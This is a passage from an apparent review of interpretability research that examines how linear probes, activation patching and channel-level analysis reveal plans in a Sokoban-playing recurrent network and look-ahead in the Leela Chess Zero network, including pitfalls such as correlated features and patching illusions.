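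A researcher fits a linear probe for b. Since a and b are identical in the data, ordinary fitting from zero gives them equal weights, say p = (1, 1). The researcher takes an example with h = (−1, −1), whose reading is −2, and edits it with α = 2. The shortfall is 4 and ‖p‖² is 2, so the edit adds p twice and produces (1, 1). The output flips, but only because the edit also changed a, so the flip doesn't show that the network uses b. Changing b alone, to give (−1, 1), would have had no effect.

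Removal goes wrong in the same way, because deleting everything that predicts b also deletes a. To check whether a deletion removed too much, Elazar and colleagues give the network the true value of the deleted property as an extra input, retrain the later part and see whether performance recovers. Here it would recover, because b always equals a and so supplies the missing information. The deletion would pass the check, but the conclusion that the network uses b would still be wrong.

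As with any proxy, the remedy is to use data in which a and b differ. A probe fitted to such data would give weight only to b, and editing along it would not change the output. Detailed predictions also help. In Othello, each square affects the legal moves differently, so editing along a probe that partly read a neighbouring square would have changed that square too, and the network's resulting wrong predictions would have raised the error count.

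*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a false positive that can arise in activation patching. In this method, which others have also used on chess networks, researchers copy part of an activation from one run into another. The copied part may lie along a direction that combines information that has no effect on the output with a pathway that could affect the output but is inactive in normal runs. Copying it can switch that pathway on and produce the expected behaviour.

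A network with three hidden numbers shows the effect. For an input x, its layer holds (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the output always equals x. The first number is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. Suppose we copy the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. This adds 2 to each of the first two numbers and turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the edit had changed the network's record of x, but the third number, which normally determines the output, is still 1.

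Makelov and colleagues conclude only that patching needs additional evidence. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The three-number network works as described whichever side is right, but it is still unclear how often similar cases mislead researchers who use sensible methods.

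Probe directions should be less vulnerable than directions that researchers choose for their effect on the output, because giving weight to a number that is always zero doesn't improve a probe's fit to normal runs. Researchers can also check whether the edited activation resembles anything the network produces in normal runs. In the toy case it doesn't, because the second number is never 2. A mismatch is a reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out the result, since Othello-GPT's responses to impossible boards were some of the best evidence that it uses its internal representation of the board.

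### Edits that fail although the network uses the property

The opposite error, concluding that a network doesn't use information when it does, is at least as easy to make. Li and colleagues found that when they changed a disc at a single layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer changed it back. Later layers also draw on the activations for earlier moves, which still described the original board. If they had edited only one layer, they might have concluded that the internal board had no influence. BERT can also recover removed information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy on words that BERT could see.

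A test can also target too late a layer. Deleting phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer had no effect, but that shows only that the final word-prediction step doesn't need them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model might process them earlier. When they hid the words to be predicted and tried each layer in turn, deletion did the most harm in the middle layers, though the harm was small for the starts of phrases.

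A network may also have more than one way to reach its answer. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of an Othello game, the network often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board correctly. It may have used a shortcut, since empty squares become more likely to be legal moves as the game goes on. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in 1,000 end games, with an average of 0.112 errors. They suggest that several circuits run in parallel. If so, deleting the board representation late in a game might do little harm even though it still influences the moves. A successful edit also doesn't show that the representation is the only influence.

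Planners add a further difficulty because a plan covers many places at once. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the Sokoban network's activations only at the square where a box, target or agent currently stood. The activations for other squares still described the old plan, and the researchers think this contradiction may have made the network malfunction. In most cases, once they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network formed a better one and followed it. A network that followed any stored route would have passed the test more easily. So when an edit fails, researchers need to find out whether the new plan had no effect on the network or the network evaluated and discarded it. They can't tell which happened from the number of successful edits.

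## Plans: probes in a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have tested plan probes most thoroughly on networks that play Sokoban. They trained probes to predict a player's later moves and edited the activations along the probes' directions. They then worked out from one network's weights how it builds its plans, which gives an independent check on the probe results.

### The game and the network

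A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor squares, with boxes and an equal number of targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and solves the level by getting every box onto a target. The levels in these experiments come from Boxoban, a public collection, and have four boxes in an 8×8 playing area. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it probably has no efficient general solution.

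Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network in 2019 as the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three layers, and each layer stores a set of numbers for every square of the board. The network keeps these numbers from one move to the next, so they act as a memory. To update a square, a layer combines the stored numbers for that square and its eight neighbours with the current board and a summary of the whole grid. Before each move, the three layers run in order three times. A last stage turns the final layer's numbers into a move.

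The DRC learns by model-free reinforcement learning, which trains it to get more reward without giving it a simulator of the game or a planning procedure. It gains 10 for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on 250 million moves, giving it the board as a set of codes. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC on about 2 billion moves, giving it a small image with one pixel per square. Their network has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than a language model.

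### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues found that the DRC solves more levels if it gets "thinking steps" before its first move. In a thinking step, the network receives the same board again and the game ignores the network's move, so the layers run three more times while the board stays the same. For Taufeeque and colleagues' network, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, and the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

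The extra time mostly prevents early mistakes. On levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Bush and colleagues built levels to provoke this mistake. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a quick reward but permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

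The agent also gains time by pacing, or walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most of these cycles began within the first five moves. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced cycles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.

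All this is what we would expect of a planner, but it doesn't prove that the network plans. Information in a DRC spreads mainly from square to neighbouring square, so even a network that used only simple heuristics might need more time to register something at the end of a long corridor. To find out whether the network was using the time to form a plan, researchers had to look at its activations.

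### What counts as a causally represented plan

Taufeeque and colleagues state precisely what it takes for a network to hold a plan and act on it. Let z_t be the network's activations at the present time t, s_k a possible state of the game at a later time k, and a_k the action that the agent takes then. The network causally represents its plan if a simple model m, such as logistic regression, meets two conditions:

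1. *Prediction.* The model gives the later actions with sufficient accuracy: a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), on average over later times k.
2. *Causality.* Editing z_t changes the later actions as the model predicts, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) still holds.

The model takes the future state s_k as an input because the network doesn't have to store its plan as an ordered list of moves. In practice, the model looks up the direction stored for the square where a box stands in s_k. These directions show where each box goes but not which box moves first.

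The causality condition excludes the player without forethought, which reacts only to the next square but would pass the prediction test. Editing its activations would not affect a move several steps later, because the player would have computed new ones from a new board by then. The definition does not require search, in which a network compares several plans before choosing one.

### Reading the plan one square at a time

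Bush and colleagues guessed that the DRC would store its plan square by square, because its layers keep the layout of the board. They probed for two properties of each square:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Both have five classes: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose a box has to go two squares right and then one square up to reach its target. Its starting square and the next one have the label "right", the square where it turns has "up", and the target has "never". Once the box leaves its starting square, the label there changes to "never", unless another box will cross that square later.

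The main probes read the 32 numbers that make up one layer's cell state (part of its memory) at a single square. A probe has one weight for each number and class, or 160 parameters in total. It can't trace a route by itself because it can't read the numbers for other squares. If it correctly predicts that a box from the far side of the level will turn left at a certain square, either the network has brought information about that box to the square, or the turn can be predicted from something about the square itself.

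To test the second possibility, Bush and colleagues used baseline probes that received only the board. These did far worse than the probes on any of the three layers. Widening the probes' input from one square to a 3×3 patch helped the baselines considerably but made little difference to the probes on activations, which suggests that the network stores the entry for a square at that square.

These baselines had the same narrow view as the probes, so the comparison is good evidence that the network gathers information from distant squares at each square. It is weaker evidence that this information is a plan, because it could instead be a map of convenient routes that the network recomputes from the board.

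A few handmade levels help separate these possibilities. When the researchers added a wall that blocked the planned route partway through a game, the readings changed to a new route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the readings changed in three of five examples and stayed with the old route in the other two. A map recomputed from the current board should have changed in all five. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop revising them. The examples are few and were selected, so they offer some evidence for this but can't show how often it happens.

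### Plans that improve before the first move

If the network uses thinking steps to plan, its plan should get closer to the agent's eventual moves during those steps. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps in 1,000 games and applied the probes after each of the 15 extra passes through the layers. Macro F1 rose over the passes for both properties in all three layers. Because the labels record what the agent did afterwards, this increase shows that the probe readings came to match its eventual behaviour more closely. The agent also had a higher success rate with thinking steps, which suggests that the later plans were often better solutions, but the increase in F1 doesn't show this by itself.

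Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar pattern when the agent paced. On hard levels, the F1 of their box probe rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at matching times outside them. Plans also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37. Pacing began when the plan was poor, with an average F1 of 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at comparable moments without one. (A separate probe for whether the agent was currently pacing did badly.)

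Bush and colleagues also followed their network through the first 50 million moves of training, fitting new probes after every million. The network began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once probes could read both properties well from its final layer. An intervention is a better test of whether one depends on the other, because many abilities improve early in training and these two could have developed together independently.

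### Forcing the agent to take the longer route

Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, making each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In one set, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. In the other, it can push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter option.

The researchers tried to make the agent take the longer route by adding the probes' weight vectors to the cell state. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they also added the vector for the appropriate direction until the agent or the box had moved that way. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length. These are the success rates in percent.

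| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's path, the standard deviation over five sets of random vectors was between 33 and 38 percentage points. This is probably because these levels offer only two routes, so any disturbance that turns the agent away from one may send it down the other. The probe vectors still did much better in every layer, and they changed the plan as well as the behaviour. In the published examples, the probes' readings showed the longer route after the edit.

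Another experiment used levels that had the same kind of corridor but that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. The edits were meant to supply the missing part of the plan. Some represented a plan to walk into the corridor, and others represented a plan to push the near box out of the way. Both kinds could make the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed, so the probe vectors can improve its play as well as worsen it.

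Whether an edit worked depended heavily on the layer. In layer 2, edits for the agent's path were highly successful, while edits for the box did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, edits for the box worked much better than edits for the agent's path. Yet the probes decoded both properties about equally well from every layer. As with Othello-GPT, a failed edit in one layer is poor evidence that the network does not use the property.

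### The same question on hard levels

In a handmade level with two good routes, a small nudge may be enough to change the agent's choice. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on Boxoban's hard levels, where the agent can't succeed by greedily pushing the nearest box onto a target. They left out the first five steps of each game when fitting the probes, because the plan is still forming then.

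Their two direction probes read 192 numbers at a square, from all three layers at once. One predicted where boxes would go, and the other where the agent would go. Two more probes predicted which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next. The box-direction probe was the most accurate, predicting box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

The researchers used the smallest edit that would bring a probe's reading to a chosen value, and they say they needed to do this to see an effect on hard levels. All figures are percentages.

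| Probe | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next-box probe had a slightly higher F1 than the agent-direction probe but a slightly smaller causal effect. Both had a far smaller effect than the box-direction probe, although their F1 scores were only 12 to 14 points lower. Anyone choosing probes by F1 alone would have badly overestimated how much their directions influence the agent.

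The average causal effect counts every edit separately. The researchers added the best-case figure because the network seemed to resist edits that would obviously ruin the level, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target lies elsewhere. For this figure, they tried all three alternative directions in each situation and counted a success if any worked without causing an obvious dead end.

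Allowing three tries raises the success rate even if dead ends play no role. If each try succeeded independently at the average rate, at least one of the three would succeed 87.0% of the time for box direction, 19.8% for agent direction, 15.6% for the next box and 13.2% for the next target. These figures are close to the best-case results. The network may well resist pushes that lead to dead ends, but the rise from 49.3% on average to 82.5% in the best case for box direction is not good evidence that it does. The average is the safer measure of how often a particular edit works, which is about half the time for box direction.

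This test also covers less of the plan than the route experiments did. The researchers edited only the current square, so a success shows that the network's entry for that square affects what happens next, but not that the network uses its entries for more distant squares before a box reaches them.

### Why the two studies differ on agent direction

Bush and colleagues' edits to the agent's path worked 90% to 99% of the time, but Taufeeque and colleagues' best-case success rate for agent direction was 20.7%. Bush and colleagues also found the agent's path easier to change than the box's route, while Taufeeque and colleagues found it much harder. Several differences between the experiments could explain these discrepancies.

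The most important difference is probably that Bush and colleagues blocked the short path at every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues set a new direction at one square and left the old path in place everywhere else. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and edited only the direction, success fell in both sets of levels, much further for the agent's path than for the box's route. They suggest that the network plans walking routes largely by avoiding squares it has marked "never".

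Both paths in Bush and colleagues' levels lead to a solution, but on a hard level an arbitrary change of direction may just take the agent away from the box it was about to push. Taufeeque and colleagues made a small level with two equally good paths, and there the agent did follow whichever path they imposed with the agent-direction probe. In other levels with several workable paths, the box-direction probe guided the agent better than the agent-direction probe. They conclude that the network relies on box directions when it has them and uses agent directions as a secondary guide.

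This would make sense in Sokoban, because while the agent is pushing a box to the right, the plan for the box already determines that the agent moves right, and a conflicting entry for the agent may have little influence. Agent directions should matter most while the agent walks between boxes, which is the situation Bush and colleagues' levels tested. The average over hard levels includes both pushing and walking.

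The studies also differ in smaller ways. Bush and colleagues labelled a square by how the agent enters it, while Taufeeque and colleagues labelled it by how the agent leaves. The two networks also had different inputs and amounts of training. The results are compatible, but they mean that the causal effect of the agent's plan varies with the edit, the level and the moment.

### Reading the plan without a probe

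A probe combines many numbers, some of which may only correlate with the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the numbers one at a time in the same network used in the hard-level experiments. Each of its three layers has a hidden state, the part of the layer's memory that it passes on to other layers, with 32 numbers for each square of the board. A channel is the grid formed by taking one of these 32 numbers at every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye.

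The researchers found that single channels hold parts of the plan. If a "right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box gets there. They call 59 of the channels path channels. Of these, 20 track box movements, 10 track the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, 8 hold the agent's next move, 8 mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

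To check the labels, the researchers erased the memory in selected channels. At each step, they set a channel's previous values to zero and let the network recompute what it could from the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than others, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

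This result fills a gap in the hard-level test. The network still received the whole board at every step and could still compute its next move, but without the route it had worked out earlier, it failed many levels it would otherwise have solved. So the stored entries matter before the agent acts on them.

The researchers then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, again counting a success if any alternative direction worked. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time and editing the agent channels 53.2%, compared with best-case figures of 82.5% and 20.7% for the probes. They conclude that the probes found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes gave weight both to path channels and to channels that were merely correlated with them. The same problem arises when two numbers always agree in the training data and a probe for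 one reads both.

The evidence for this is strong for the agent channels, where the success rate more than doubled, but weak for the box channels, where the difference is only 3.8 points and the error margins (2.1 and 2.5 points) overlap. The levels may also have differed in difficulty, because the probe scores came from hard levels and the later study used medium ones unless it stated otherwise. Steering the network with the box-direction probe seems to have worked about as well as using the channels themselves.

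Even 53.2% probably understates the influence of the agent channels. Taufeeque and colleagues note that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but they did not restrict the test to those moments. In their account, this is because some agent channels copy the box route, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand to push, while others fill in the walk to the next box. Another set of channels picks out the entry at the agent's own square, and the last stage turns it into a move. Editing these next-move channels succeeded about 99% of the time, but they contain no plan beyond the next step.

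### How the network extends and prunes a route

Because the plan sits in identifiable channels, the researchers could examine the weights that connect them. These weights are arranged in 3×3 tables called kernels, which determine how a square's new value depends on the old values at that square and the squares around it. Many kernels between path channels copy activity to a neighbouring square, and the researchers call these plan-extension kernels.

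Take an idealised corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The agent needs to push right from squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The network builds this route from both ends:

1. The kernels that read the board activate the "right" channel where the box stands, at square 1, and just before the target, at square 5.
2. A forward kernel copies the activity from square 1 to square 2, while a backward kernel copies it from square 5 to square 4.
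3. The same kernels act again, and both ends reach square 3. The route is now complete.

Other kernels let a route turn a corner by passing activity from one direction's channels to another's. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Walls and targets put negative values into the channels, which stop a route from running through an obstacle or past its destination.

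Negative values also remove routes that lead nowhere. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the route through the same kernels and cancels the last few entries. Once the cancellation reaches a junction, another branch can grow. The researchers observed this in a 20×20 level, then made the negative values near the wall positive. With that change, the network kept the bad branch and tried to run the route through the wall.

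They repeated the intervention in 512 levels, at places where a plan entry lost more than half its strength in one step, just after the value at a neighbouring square had been negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, and in 48.9% for channels that hold moves due soon. Negative values in the latter channels also have other functions, which makes the lower figure less of a problem.

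One of these jobs is choosing between routes. If two directions are active at the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections that cause this suppression left both routes active.

The network usually selects short routes because they connect first. In one test, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network completed both and selected the longer one. It has no separate penalty for length that would have corrected this.

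The account also helped the researchers repair a failure. The network's original last stage fits only 10×10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier replaced it with probes for the next action, which work on boards of any size. With these probes, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 15×15 but failed on all the larger ones they tried. The later study found that the plan faded as it grew longer. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2, and the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. Larger factors could make the network unstable. A wrong account of how the network stores its routes would probably not have led them to such a specific repair.

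### What the probes found and what they missed

The channels confirm the main finding from the probes, that the network stores future pushes at the squares where they will happen, well before it makes them. Bush and colleagues also saw the probe readings spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and guessed that the network plans from both ends. The kernels show that a DRC trained separately by another team does this. Small linear probes were a reliable guide to the form of the plan and the rough order in which it develops.

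The edits were much less reliable for the agent's own path, with a success rate of 20.7%. Better-chosen edits to the same network worked more than half the time. Researchers who saw only the lower rate could easily have dismissed the agent's plan as a by-product.

The probes also missed part of the plan because of how researchers had defined the labels. A square's label records only the next push, so when two boxes will cross a square in different directions, even an accurate probe learns to report only the first push. The network represents both pushes, using short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for steps 10 to 50. If one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downwards, a long-term channel holds the downward push until the first box has gone. The network then transfers it to a short-term channel.

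Many channels are also offset from the board, so the entry for one square may sit a square or two away. Taufeeque and colleagues measured these shifts and corrected for them. The earlier probes read all their numbers from a single position, so they probably mixed entries for neighbouring squares, and editing along their directions may have altered entries for squares the researchers meant to leave alone.

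Even the detailed account doesn't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. It also doesn't explain why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The probes can't explain these choices either, because arrows on the floor don't record the order in which the agent will follow them.

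### Other networks and other tasks

Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels and plan-extension kernels in four more DRCs that they trained from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically, which was less exact than inspection by eye, but the overall structure was similar in each network.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a network without memory, on Sokoban. A box-direction probe on all its layers had an F1 of 84.5%, close to the DRC's 86.4%. The ResNet's plan did not improve from one move to the next, because the network computed everything again for each board. A smaller DRC, with one layer that runs once per move, had an F1 of 72.3% and was worse at predicting distant moves. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary probing results for a DRC that plays Mini PacMan.

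All these networks play games on a visible grid, which makes probing much easier. The DRC's layers preserve the layout of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for the entry about each square. The game has only four moves, so they could list the possible entries in advance. Every game also ends quickly and leaves a complete record, from which they could take the labels. These advantages disappear when a language model plans an essay or a piece of software. Its plan might concern topics, functions or intermediate results, at no predictable position in its activations, and the model might never carry the plan out. A researcher would have to guess the plan's form and location before training a probe, and the probe might fail just because the guess was wrong.

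## Whether a network searches: chess, Sokoban and regression

The Sokoban network holds a plan and acts on it, but it could do both without comparing that plan with another one. The difference matters for learned optimisers because a network that searches has to score candidate plans, and those scores are a good place to look for its objective. If the network instead extends a route until it reaches a target, it may not compute any such scores.

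### What a probe would have to find

Taufeeque and colleagues count a network as searching even if the plans it compares are incomplete and it evaluates them by rough heuristics. To show search in this sense, researchers would need evidence of three things:

- Rival plans. The activations hold at least two candidate plans for the same situation, including one that the network will reject.
- A value for each plan. Some quantity in the activations tracks how well each candidate would turn out, and not just how good the current position is.
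- A choice that follows the values. If researchers raise the value of the rejected plan and leave everything else alone, the network adopts it.

Rejected plans are hard to probe for, because labels taken from the agent's later moves leave them out. The Sokoban probes also give a single direction for each square, so where two candidate routes cross, the probes can show only one. Researchers can instead use positions with exactly two sensible options, so that they know in advance what the rejected plan would be.

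A search also doesn't have to hold all its candidate plans at once. It can evaluate them one at a time and keep only the best so far, but it must also keep that plan's value to compare with the next one's. Failing to find two plans held at the same time is therefore weaker evidence against search than failing to find any values.

### Dropped and redrawn plans in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They count signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation. In one example, the probe readings first trace a short route from a box to a target. That route is impossible, and the readings change to a longer one that works. In another example, the plan for the left-most box switches to a different target. They liken the agent's procedure to a parallel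 search from both ends.

These examples show that the network replaces bad plans, but it might do so without comparing them with better ones. If a route grows one square at a time and gets stuck at a wall, a simple rule that erases stuck routes would leave room for another, and the readings would look the same as if the network had compared the routes.

In contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that their own network does not search by generating and evaluating several plans. They did see plans change. In one level, the box probe first predicted that a box would go down and then right, and later predicted the different route that the box actually took. But they found no evidence that the network held two plans at the same time, and no mechanism for comparing values.

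They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of partial solutions and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total cost. The number of positions it examines is a rough measure of how much searching a level requires. If the network searched similarly, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* examines more positions. The researchers found only a weak relationship. This is evidence against the network using a search like A*, but other levels might be hard for a search that uses a different heuristic to estimate cost.

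One failure also suggests that the agent does not predict the outcome of its complete plan. In a level the researchers made up, it tries indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target. Even a crude prediction of the outcome should rule out this plan.

The two teams disagree less than it seems. Bush and colleagues' conditions allow an agent to form one plan at a time and repair it, while Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires it to choose among competing plans. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that most of their evidence fits both search and heuristics that gradually improve a single plan.

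### The value probe

The most direct attempt to find values used a probe. Besides choosing moves, the Sokoban network outputs an estimate of the total reward it will collect from the current position onwards. Training uses this estimate to judge whether moves turned out better or worse than expected. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict it from the network's activations, in three versions:

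| What the probe reads in one layer | R-squared, by layer |
|---|---|
| All 100 squares separately | 97.7% to 99.7% |
| The average over all squares | 95.2% to 99.5% |
| A single square | 41.0% to 79.2% |

The network computes its value estimate from the final layer, so that layer had to contain the information in some form. An R-squared of 99.7% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network evaluates its plans. The more useful result is that averaging over the squares barely lowers the R-squared, even though it discards all information about where things are.

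Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes are probably counting the steps in the agent's plan. Suppose two boxes are left and the agent will solve the level in 30 steps, never stepping on the same square twice. Ignoring the discount that training applies to later rewards, its remaining reward is 10 for solving the level, plus 2 for the boxes, minus 3 for the steps, which makes 9. Now suppose one of the numbers stored at each square is 1 if the agent will step there and 0 if it won't. Its average over the 100 squares is 0.3, and 12 − 10 × 0.3 is also 9. A linear probe can therefore recover the value from the plan's length. The direction probes had already shown that the network stores which squares the agent will visit.

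Other proxies have the same problem, but the labels here had a further limitation. Each position has one value, based on what the agent is expected to do, so the training data didn't teach the probe to distinguish a good plan from a bad one on the same board. The single-square probes might still have done so if squares on different candidate routes carried different values. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a pattern in maps of these probes' readings and found none. The check was reasonable, but they did it by eye, and it would have missed a value stored in a form that doesn't resemble the overall estimate.

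### What pruning adds

The later study of path channels in the same network found something closer to search than the value probe did. Competing routes suppress each other and negative values erase blocked routes, so the network holds alternative plans for a while, at least in part, and has a mechanism that chooses between them.

The network seems to lack a value in the ordinary sense. Its choice depends on the strength of the activations, which in turn depends on factors such as which route connects first. This is why it selected the longer of two planted routes, which an evaluation based on expected reward would not have done.

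Pruning does respond to one kind of predicted outcome, the failure of a route that runs into a wall. Someone could fairly call this a search with a very crude evaluation. But a researcher hoping to find the network's objective by locating its scores would find only a test of whether a route is blocked and a race between the remaining routes.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test, because a good move often depends on the opponent's reply. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program, which explores lines of play and runs the network on each position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters. It receives one position, runs once through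 its 15 layers and outputs a probability for every legal move, so any looking ahead has to happen inside those layers. It still plays well. A public bot that uses a slightly smaller network of this kind has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

The network keeps a separate activation for each of the 64 squares in every layer. As in Sokoban, the researchers used this layout to decide where to look. They guessed that the network would store information about a future move at the squares involved in that move.

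They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They removed the puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough for those, along with the ones that Leela got wrong and the ones where the opponent's best reply wasn't fairly obvious. That left 22,500. In a typical example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The square h4 is the destination of the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should matter before anyone has moved.

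#### Patching one square at a time

For every puzzle, the researchers altered the position by adding, removing or moving a single piece. They chose a change that stopped the winning move from working but hardly affected the smaller network's output, so the difference was probably subtle. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the activation for one square at one layer with the corresponding activation from the altered position.

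In layer 10, doing this at the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves. Doing the same at those squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

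The important square also changed from layer to layer. In early layers it was the altered square, in the middle layers the third move's destination, and in late layers the first move's destination, where the network forms its decision. We would expect this order if the network works out a later move and then uses it to choose the first.

#### Following the information between squares

Information moves between squares through attention heads, which let each square draw on the activations of other squares with varying weights. One head in layer 12 had a much larger effect than any other. It often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination, which Jenner and colleagues describe as moving it "backward in time". The head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two destinations to zero lowered the log odds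 of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. The researchers found 78 whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, they blocked the information that rook heads carry away from h4, except to the rook's starting square. The network could still represent the move to h4, but not what a rook would attack from there. This kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

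#### Reading the third move

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's destination. It takes the activations at the first move's destination and at a candidate square, multiplies each by a learned matrix, and uses the dot product of the results as the candidate's score. An attention head compares two squares in the same way. The probe was right 92% of the time on activations from after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

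The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line, so it doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where zeroing the one special weight in the layer-12 head had less effect than zeroing all the others.

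Even with these limits, this is good evidence that a network can use information about a future move within a single run, but it isn't evidence of search. Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play per puzzle and say they didn't test whether Leela compares different lines.

### Further ahead, and along two lines

A year later, Cruz (2025) ran that test in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using the same network and similar methods to examine how far ahead the network looks and whether it follows more than one line of play.

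The network looks ahead further than the third move, but less reliably the further it looks. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be near the limit, because patching its destination had only a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than a probe on a random network. The head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth and, weakly, from the seventh. Cruz takes this to mean the network has learned a general mechanism rather than a separate one for each move.

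But the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves share a destination. The layer-12 head was most important in puzzles where the opponent captures on the first move's destination and the third move goes elsewhere. In some other types, no single head had a strong effect. The layer-12 head also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while a different head in the same layer was more active when it didn't. Probes could also read the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching those squares had little direct effect, so the replies may influence the decision indirectly or not at all.

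To look for rival lines, Cruz selected puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves at least a 30% probability and predicted the rest of both lines confidently. The moves he wanted to compare also had to have different destinations. Out of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified. In these positions, patching the third move's destination in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the *other* line. The effect worked in both directions. The layer-12 head also appeared to carry information along each line separately.

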